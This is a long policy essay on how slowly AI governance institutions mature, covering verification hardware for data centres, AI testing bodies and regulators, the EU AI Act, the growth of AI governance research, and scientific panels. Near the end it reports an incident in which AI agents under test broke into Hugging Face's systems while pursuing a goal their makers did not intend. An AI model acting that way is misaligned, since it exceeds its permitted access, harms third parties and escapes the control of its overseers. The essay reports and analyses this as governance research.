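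Harack and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that training can spread across many small sites and that militaries will want to keep their uses of AI secret, both of which make verification harder. They are more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about add-on devices, which they think might take as little as several months of focused work. The estimates differ partly because a device on a network cable is simpler than a tamper-proof enclosure around every chip.

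The agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small group of people produced them. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. All the estimates also assume that governments want the technology and pay for it. Nearly two years after Scher and Thiergart published theirs, IFP found that most of the promising methods still had no working prototype.

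Much of this technology is therefore a five-year investment. If work began in earnest in January 2027, the technology would have a 59% chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives, assuming a 10% chance of arrival each year, and a 77% chance assuming 5%. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, governments would have little beyond inspections, staff reports, intelligence and perhaps some early taps and sensors.

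These odds don't account for any effect of verification on the arrival date, although one of its main purposes is to support an agreement to delay AI. Having the technology ready might make such an agreement more likely. About 40 specialists discussed this at a workshop in Berkeley without reaching a clear consensus, according to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account. Some thought working technology would counter the common argument that a country that slows down will lose to its rivals. Others thought governments currently see more benefit than risk in rapid progress and would not change course just because they could verify an agreement.

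### What twenty years would add

If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the parts of verification technology that depend on trust between rivals would benefit most from the extra time. Open designs for secure processors exist, but they are far slower than leading AI chips. In twenty years, engineers from several countries could develop better designs and perhaps manufacture them together. If replacing the chips in use with secure ones takes up to five years, there would also be time for about four rounds of replacement, each of which could fix flaws that attackers found in the previous one.

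A register of AI chips would also become more complete over time. Chips sold before tracking began are hard to find, but they wear out or become too slow to matter. A register that started in 2027 would probably cover most of the useful chips by 2045. Protection for model weights could take many years to develop, so it may be ready only if transformative AI arrives late.

Other parts could become obsolete within a few years, especially an agreement's limits on computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 41 in five. In the example above, a violation that took 3 million chip-hours would take 1 million a year later. The inspectors' margin of 2.01 million would then be far too loose, and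 they would have to lower the limit and check more precisely.

This matters a great deal if governments want to keep everyone's AI below a fixed level of ability, because inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller users and intrude more and more on privacy. It matters less if an agreement covers only the world's most capable models, since whoever has the most chips will probably still train those.

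Limits on the data that groups of chips can exchange depend on how models are currently trained. Chips running a model exchange mostly text, but chips training one together also have to exchange large updates to the model. For one large model, Scher and Thiergart estimated that running it would require about 85 kilobytes a second and training it at least 13.1 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would leave running the model almost unaffected and slow training about a hundredfold.

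Scher and Thiergart's estimate for training already assumed that researchers could reduce the data exchanged by a factor of 10,000. A further hundredfold reduction would make the limit useless. They thought this unlikely, but they also warned that training might come to consist mostly of running existing models to produce data for new ones, which the limit would not prevent.

Chips that can only run models face the same danger, and engineers may never make them secure. MIRI's *Summary*, an update of Scher and Thiergart's findings, notes that companies now sell chips specialised for running models. A determined state might still find a way to train on them. Sensor programs like Kimpson's need new recordings whenever operators introduce a new type of work, and probably for each new chip.

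Even the layers of verification that need no technology could weaken. Whistleblower programmes and interviews work best when a violation requires many people. If AI systems take over most AI research, a government could break an agreement with far fewer witnesses.

A funder who cares about the 2040s should therefore favour trusted components, secure facilities and chip registers over detectors for a particular chip or training method. Early detectors may still be worth building for the experience, as the weaker nuclear verification systems were, because engineers who have watched attackers defeat one sensor will design a better one next time.

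### Money and working hardware

This work has received little funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in planned grants, of which $2.7 million came from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. Earendil received the most, about $1.3 million for two projects on security and standards, followed by the engineering firm Amodo Design with $1.2 million. The company TamperSec received $461,000, and most of the rest went to American universities.

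In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered a further $2–10 million. It favoured designs that developers could start using within one to five years and that would fit existing chips, and it invited teams to attack the designs. Longview thought that a good device could deter a state from cheating secretly, though none would stop a state willing to break the rules openly.

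Even if Longview awarded the full $10 million, the two rounds would total $14 million. That is less than the Berkner panel proposed in 1959 for a single year of seismology, even before adjusting for inflation. IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, while McAleese counted about 1,100 in AI safety as a whole.

In 2026 some of this work moved from proposals to hardware tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's pilot system, which runs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, uses network taps and repeats computations to check them. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of servers with slightly older Nvidia chips. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls the testbed's test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. Both descriptions come from the builders and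 concern unfinished work, so they show that testing has begun but not how well the devices resist attack.

Participants in the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed that the first system to build is one in which the operator declares its work and inspectors check it with add-on devices and a separate cluster that lets very little data out. This is close to the check described above, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. The participants also concluded that small demonstrations with ordinary commercial parts could closely resemble the equipment a treaty would need, which lowers the cost of starting. However, they considered the field badly short of people and money.

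### The July letter and the proposals that followed

The subject got much more attention on 28 July 2026, when employees of AI companies published their open letter on pacing AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who moved from OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It does not call for an immediate slowdown.

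IFP responded in August with detailed proposals. It argued that, without better technology, governments wanting a reliable agreement would have to use crude methods such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Better verification would let them restrict the most dangerous research and leave other uses of AI alone.

Its central proposal is an AI Verification Consortium of companies, philanthropists and government, with the US testing body CAISI as one of its leaders. No organisation is responsible for having the technology ready in time. The consortium would decide what inspectors must be able to check and by when, and pay teams to develop the methods.

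The consortium would also provide testbeds, because researchers need chips they can take apart and break. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so all of the 2024 flexHEG funding would have bought one rack. An ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

IFP also wants a contest in which teams receive their own small clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without being detected, or by proving that another team had broken one. This would test the equipment against people with a reason to cheat, which laboratory studies rarely do. Kimpson, for instance, did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after seeing how the detector responds.

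The most ambitious proposal is a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether all the components work together at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects in which intelligence agencies look for ways to evade the checks. It also asks two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to start verification programmes. Companies are unlikely to pay for the early research because it has no clear commercial use.

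It is unclear whether the US government has acted on any of these proposals. Amodo's pilot and Lucid's testbed already do some of the same work on a small scale. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Audits of American companies could give engineers some practice, but the United States could not use them to check whether China was keeping to an agreement.

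An agreement with China would also need Chinese experts who had examined the equipment and were willing to vouch for it. The Berkeley participants found that mainland China has a small but growing AI safety community and almost nobody working on treaty verification. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Seismologists from rival countries had worked together in the Group of Scientific Experts for 18 years before negotiations on a complete test ban opened, and AI verification has no comparable group.

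## Regulators with their own technical staff

A country that signed an agreement on AI or passed its own safety law would need a domestic authority to enforce it. That authority would need legal powers and staff who can judge a company's evidence independently. American drug regulation is a well-documented example of how long both can take to build. It began with a labeling law in 1906, and its most famous test came in 1960.

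### From labels to safety reviews, 1906 to 1938

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the sale of adulterated or mislabelled drugs across state lines. Companies did not have to test a drug or show it to anyone before selling it. The Bureau of Chemistry, in the Department of Agriculture, enforced the law by taking offenders to court one at a time. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about what a drug contained but not about what it cured. Congress extended the Act to false claims about cures a year later, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

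The bureau's successor, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sought a stronger law in 1933, and Congress argued over it for five years. In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered most of the supply. They could legally seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

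Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. It required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling the drug.

### The thalidomide application

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the previous month. Kelsey found that much of the clinical evidence consisted of doctors' testimonials, and that the company knew little about how the body absorbed the drug. She told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, a new 60-day review period began.

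In February 1961 Kelsey read in a British medical journal that some long-term users had developed nerve damage, which Merrell had not reported to her. She asked for more data and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborns. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, the drug harmed about 10,000 children.

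Kelsey had been at the FDA for only a month when the application arrived, so she depended heavily on what others had built there. The 1938 law put the burden of proof on Merrell, so she could delay approval without proving that the drug was dangerous. The FDA employed seven full-time and four part-time doctors to review drugs, and a chemist and a pharmacologist worked with her on this one. The agency had also handled thousands of applications, which gave reviewers a working standard for what a complete one should contain. She also had years of training. As a student in Chicago in 1937 she had helped investigate the poisonous elixir, and during the war she had found that rabbit fetuses could not break down a drug that adult rabbits could.

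Britain had capable pharmacologists too, but no law required anyone to review a drug before sale, and thalidomide had been on the market there since 1958. American reviewers probably would not have stopped Merrell either if they had lacked the legal authority to keep the drug off the market.

American protection still had large gaps. The 1938 law barely controlled drug trials, so Merrell had legally given more than 1,000 doctors some 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to try on patients. The FDA had no list of who had taken them. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill had made little progress until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a new law that October. It required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials, and ended approval by default.

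Even then, the FDA needed years to put the new law into practice. It did not have enough reviewers to check whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to help. Congress had required "adequate and well-controlled" studies, but the FDA did not define that phrase in detailed regulations until 1970. Companies challenged the FDA's approach in court until the Supreme Court largely upheld it in 1973, 11 years after the law passed.

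### Two bodies that test AI models

In 2023, the British and American governments set up bodies to test AI models. Neither body is a regulator, because neither can order a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, lists more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting top technical people for less than companies pay. Several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect.

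The institute's access to new models depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute would need legislation to compel access.

The institute's leadership has changed too. By mid-2026 it had an interim director, who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November it had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). These changes do not seem to have altered the institute's work much.

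The American body has been far less stable. It started as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop reported that its main role looked much the same, although its mandate now put more weight on national security and foreign AI.

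CAISI then had three heads in four months. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still onboarding and picked Chris Fall instead. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head. A department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026).

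CAISI's duties were also in dispute. In June 2026 President Trump gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. That month the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to let it continue. Publication may not have stopped completely at first, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of a Chinese model, published a week after those reports.

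CAISI now has its third name since 2023. By November the centre still had no permanent head and had lost staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress test results, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more influence and money.

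Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by writing it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to do this, which passed a House committee in June. But a statute would not guarantee competent leaders or the freedom to publish.

### What $84 million a year would buy

CAISI's budget is small. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A loan from a government technology fund raised CAISI's total to about $15 million, compared with the roughly $80 million a year that the British institute spends.

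In 2026, IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A limited version, able to run basic tests on new models, would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million the president requested for 2027. A version able to carry out all of the tasks would cost $84 million. In its later report on automated AI R&D, IFP called that budget and a staff of 184 a minimum, because managing a rapid acceleration in AI would take considerably more. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to put CAISI into law, suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

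Employees account for about 77% of the $84 million. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and a full cost of about $350,000 per employee, so 184 employees cost $64.4 million. Adding 10% for other overheads gives $70.8 million. Outside contracts add 10% of that sum and computing adds 8%, for a total of $83.6 million. At the same rates, $10 million pays for 22 people and $27 million for 59.

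The estimate allows less than $6 million for computing, which may be too little. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). IFP also expects that CAISI could use many of its tests for years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, since METR has already had to build harder tasks to keep up with new models.

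### Which parts of competence take time

With enough money, a testing body can acquire much of its competence within a few years. The British institute hired its technical staff in under three years. CAISI could move faster by borrowing experts from other agencies, and the Commerce Department could shift existing NIST funds to it without waiting for Congress. IFP also wants CAISI to place employees inside AI companies, where they would learn about research projects and unreleased models much sooner than outsiders.

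Precedent takes longer to build, because a regulator has to decide cases one after another and see how they turn out. Each decision helps companies understand what evidence they need, and mistakes expose gaps in the tests. Even if a government hires 50 more reviewers in a year, they won't have ten years of finished cases to learn from.

A new inspector can learn the procedures in a classroom, but learns from site visits what companies tend to hide. An inspector of AI companies would have to recognise, for example, that a company had tested a weaker version of a model than the one it sold. People from the industry may already know such tricks and so need less training.

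Companies also need time to trust a regulator with their secrets, and one political decision can damage that trust. The British institute had worked with AI companies for almost three years when the White House interrupted its access. A legal right to test models would have made access depend less on trust, though British law might not have compelled American companies to supply unreleased models.

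Authority that courts have upheld is probably the slowest part to build, because a company can challenge a rule only once it exists, and each appeal has to wait for the ruling before it. The FDA's dispute over efficacy lasted 11 years. Until the courts settle such a dispute, a regulator cannot be sure its strongest powers will survive a company's challenge.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act shows how long an AI law can take to come into full effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or lending decisions, were due to start in August 2026 and include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Duties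 for AI built into products with separate safety rules, such as lifts and toys, were to follow a year later.

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and companies were waiting for European standards bodies to turn them into specifications that engineers could test against. Several governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the law. An amendment postponed the two sets of duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set would have applied.

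The first high-risk duties will therefore start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, if nobody postpones them again. Enforcement will take longer because the authorities must investigate companies and defend their decisions in court.

The table shows the chance that transformative AI would not yet have arrived by the end of each of these steps if a government began the step in January 2027 and took as long as its predecessor.

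| Step | Example | Time taken | 10% hazard rate | 5% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 100 technical staff | UK AI Security Institute | About 3 years | 73% | 86% |
| Turn a proposal into binding duties | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 6.6 years | 50% | 71% |
| Settle a new standard in court | US drug efficacy rule, 1962–1973 | 11 years | 31% | 57% |
| Build up a long record of cases | US drug safety reviews, 1938–1960 | 22 years | 10% | 32% |

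The last row is an upper limit, since nobody knows whether the FDA would have handled thalidomide as well after five or ten years of reviews. A government could also take several of these steps at once. If AI arrives in 2028, a regulator that starts now will have some capable staff and little else. If it arrives in 2045, a regulator that gains its powers in 2033 will have had about 12 years of casework.

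### Whether to build early

Some people object to building a regulator early because its rules may fit the wrong technology. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on AI systems built for particular purposes. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while lawmakers were still considering the proposal, and they had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Under that chapter, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, matching a 2024 model trained at that threshold would take only 1/27 as much computation by 2027.

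Laws can leave such details open. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, and in 1962 Congress left the FDA to define a well-controlled study. This lets regulators set the details as they learn, but companies have to wait to find out what the law requires, as they have in Europe.

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as capture. The risk is high in AI because much of the expertise is inside a few companies, so a regulator has to recruit from them, and its employees may hope to return. Large companies can also afford paperwork that would put a small competitor out of business. IFP warns against any regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a small group of companies, but its own plan would place CAISI employees inside AI companies and let CAISI pay those companies for safety work, which could make the centre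 reluctant to criticise them. CAISI is already responsible for both testing American models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

If the centre published its results, outsiders could compare them with their own and detect capture more easily. The halt in publication is therefore a more serious loss than the name changes. Paying experts enough to keep them in government would also help.

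A regulator can do harm even if nobody captures it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries. An AI regulator could delay useful products for years before the danger it was set up to prevent appears, and that harm grows if transformative AI arrives late.

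Maintaining a regulator through a long wait is also expensive, and the regulator may weaken in the meantime. At $84 million a year, CAISI would cost about $1.5 billion by the start of 2045, before inflation. If a government had a 5% chance each year of gutting or abolishing such a body, the body would have an 81% chance of lasting four years but only a 40% chance of lasting 18. CAISI's troubles suggest that the real risk could be higher. They came during rapid progress and growing public alarm, so a lack of danger cannot explain them.

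The FDA survived the 22 years before thalidomide partly because it had ordinary work. Companies kept inventing drugs, and reviewing them maintained the staff's skills. An AI regulator would need a similar supply of routine cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set standards for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, so that a separate body can certify the firms that do the tests. They also warn against stretching the technical staff too thinly. Such work would be useful even if transformative AI were decades away.

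Many of these objections are weaker against a government that hires technical staff and develops ways to measure AI systems before it writes detailed rules. Staff who test models and collect accident reports can find out which dangers are real, and they will know how to regulate if the government later decides to. If it never regulates, it will have lost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. IFP's proposals for CAISI mostly follow this order, and they include voluntary guidelines for companies on handling very rapid progress.

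The thalidomide case supports this approach only up to a point. Kelsey's knowledge mattered because a law passed 22 years earlier let her delay the drug's sale. A testing body with excellent staff but no powers could have warned doctors about the weak evidence, but Merrell could have sold the drug anyway. A reasonable compromise is to pass a narrow law early that gives the testing body the right to examine the most capable models before release and to demand the company's evidence. Detailed standards can wait until the staff have enough cases to base them on. The testing body could then start building precedent, which is slow work, without fixing rules for technology that does not yet exist.

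## New research fields and standing scientific panels

A regulator must hire people who already understand its subject, but in 2016 almost nobody studied how governments should handle advanced AI. Founding a research field takes longer than training one researcher, because the field's first members must work out the questions before they can teach anyone else. An international scientific panel can start work much sooner, but governments may take decades to act on its findings.

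### How AI governance became a field

Toby Ord recalls in his essay for Forethought that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Dafoe was then a Yale professor who studied war and peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's short biography of him. In 2016 he founded the group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

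| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Dafoe founds the group at Yale |
| 2017 | He writes the first draft of a research agenda |
| 2018 | The group becomes a centre at Oxford, with five full-time researchers, and publishes the agenda |
| 2019 | Its first doctoral student graduates and its first five fellows arrive |
| 2021 | The centre leaves Oxford and becomes an independent non-profit |
| 2022 | It trains 12 fellows |
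| 2023 | Governments suddenly want advice, and the centre trains 24 fellows |
| 2025 | It trains 81 fellows, some of them in Washington for the first time |
| 2026 | It trains more than 100 fellows a year |

Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), gave newcomers a list of problems to work on. It distinguished AI governance, which deals with the institutions that build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with how engineers build it. Dafoe divided the research into three areas: what AI may be able to do and how soon; how companies, governments and the public will compete over it; and which institutions people would ideally create to manage it. He set no priorities among the problems because he wanted researchers to specialise in whatever suited them.

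Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading AI company that realises it could reach superhuman ability in areas such as persuasion, cyber operations or AI research within 6 to 24 months. By then it would be too late to start working out what to advise the company or its government. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would surpass people at every task within ten years, and a 25% chance within twenty. He was therefore preparing for something that experts thought was probably more than twenty years away.

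The field stayed tiny for years. When Dafoe described his unfinished agenda in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, almost a dozen people were working with him. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* lists only five full-time researchers; the rest were affiliates. Many people were interested in the field well before governments were. GovAI's first fellowship, in summer 2019, drew more than 250 applications for five places, according to its *Annual Report 2019*.

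### What came from starting early

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought AI to public attention, and in 2023 governments acted quickly. The United States issued an executive order on AI, and the European Union negotiated the last parts of its AI Act. In November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where countries agreed that the most capable AI needed joint action on safety, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes officials who felt pressure to act but did not know what to do and could not find enough experts. GovAI wrote memos for the British government and lent it staff.

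The early start mattered most for senior people, because a government that wanted someone with five years' experience in 2023 could find one only because a few people had started by 2018. Jade Leung joined the centre by 2018 and finished a doctorate in 2019 on who had controlled earlier strategic technologies, such as aerospace and cryptography. She went on to lead governance work at OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Markus Anderljung, a project manager at the centre in 2018, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Dafoe now directs safety and governance work on frontier AI at Google DeepMind.

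Junior staff took less time to train. Lennart Heim came to GovAI as a fellow with little experience and became a leading figure in the field within two years. He could have started in 2021 and still been ready for the events of 2023, but he needed an established centre to train him.

Public attention has contributed more to the field's size. GovAI's fellowship grew by 34% a year from 2019 to 2022, and by 89% a year from 2022 to 2025. At the earlier rate, it would have had about 29 fellows in 2025 instead of 81. Applications grew even faster, rising more than a hundredfold in three years according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*. They reached 18,000 in 2025. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many of those jobs did not exist before 2023.

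After seven years, the early work had produced fewer ready policies than one might expect. GovAI wrote in its 2023 report that the main policy options were still unclear and concrete proposals were scarce. Some of its research was ready in time. Its researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and detailed case for regulating the most capable models, which witnesses soon cited to Congress. But such a paper is still far from a bill that lawmakers can pass.

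That shortage was harmful because the political opportunity did not last. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, looking back after almost two years, concludes that advocates tried to do more than the opportunity allowed. By then, California's safety bill SB 1047 had failed, and the American executive order was in danger because its supporters had not protected it from party politics. Britain's commitments had mostly survived a change of government.

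Most of this history comes from GovAI's own annual reports, which also serve to attract donors. Leung or Anderljung might have reached similar positions by another route, and nobody has measured how much worse government decisions would have been without the field. The strongest evidence for starting early is that governments looked for experienced people and there were very few.

If a new field founded in January 2027 also needed seven years before governments wanted its people, it would have a 48% chance of getting that far before transformative AI arrives, assuming an annual hazard rate of 10%, and a 70% chance at 5%. But ChatGPT determined when governments became interested, so the seven years don't really measure how long the field took to mature. If governments had become interested in 2019, they would have found a centre with seven researchers and a year-old agenda.

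### What the climate panel achieved

A scientific panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence before they negotiate. The best-known precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. It published its first report in 1990, and that December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty. Governments adopted that treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992.

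Earlier measurements and a planned summit help explain why the treaty came only four years after the panel was founded. Scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide continuously in Hawaii since 1958, so the first report could draw on three decades of data. Before the report came out, governments had also decided to hold a large environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, which gave the negotiators a deadline.

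The greatest achievement of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is that governments seldom dispute the basic science when they negotiate, since they have approved the summaries of its reports. But governments still have not cut emissions enough. The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set some for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

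The Paris Agreement was adopted 27 years after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded. If work on an AI agreement began in January 2027 and took as long, the agreement would have a 6% chance of arriving before transformative AI at an annual hazard rate of 10%, and a 25% chance at 5%.

The panel is also slow because governments help choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that a full cycle of reports takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. If AI time horizons kept doubling at METR's latest rate, they would double 20 times in six years, and most of an AI report produced on that schedule would be out of date before governments approved it.

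### The International AI Safety Report

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI, and both work much faster than the climate panel. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads about 100 experts who summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. Its advisory panel has members from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

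Experts began publishing short updates to the *International AI Safety Report* because a year proved too long to wait between editions. The second update, from November 2025, counts at least 12 companies that had published frameworks for testing dangerous abilities and limiting the risks, more than twice as many as a year before. It also warns that attackers need relatively few resources to corrupt a model's training data, whatever the model's size.

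The report also shows how one early investment can help another. Its interim edition cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, and GovAI lists the first full report among the projects that drew on its research.

### The UN's scientific panel

The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established on 26 August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do, and it can publish shorter briefs in between. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it could not assess some of the activities that an arms agreement would most need to cover.

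The UN scientific panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects in the report, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on a risk is clear.

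Some of the UN panel's evidence quickly became outdated. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for software tasks.

The first brief followed on 21 September and examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel was worried because the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let them. Researchers had long warned that these three conditions together could lead to a loss of control. The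 panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, but it did not predict that they will fail. Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies had offered no convincing technical solutions to risks they themselves call catastrophic (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

The panel can work this quickly because governments do not approve its findings, but the findings may carry less authority as a result. A government that has approved a climate summary line by line cannot easily reject it later, but no government has endorsed the UN panel's conclusions. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that those countries wanted a bigger role in guiding the panel and nominating experts, and that richer countries refused. Oweke also notes that the briefs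 get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Critics have already questioned the panel's independence. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and the resolution that created the panel did not settle how it should write its own rules. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These complaints are serious because the panel's influence depends on trust. But few AI experts have no connection to the industry or its investors, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude many of the people who know most.

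Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU made the role of the people who design AI systems clearer, and he fears that policies based on the panel's definition will make it harder to hold those people responsible. The panel could correct the definition in a later report.

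If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the panel will have published one or two annual reports and some briefs, which could still help governments respond to particular incidents. If it arrives in 2045, the panel could have published about 18 reports, and governments would know how often its warnings had been right. A body on the climate panel's schedule would have completed about three assessments by then. Bengio leads both AI bodies, so governments should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

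### Research that would take people decades

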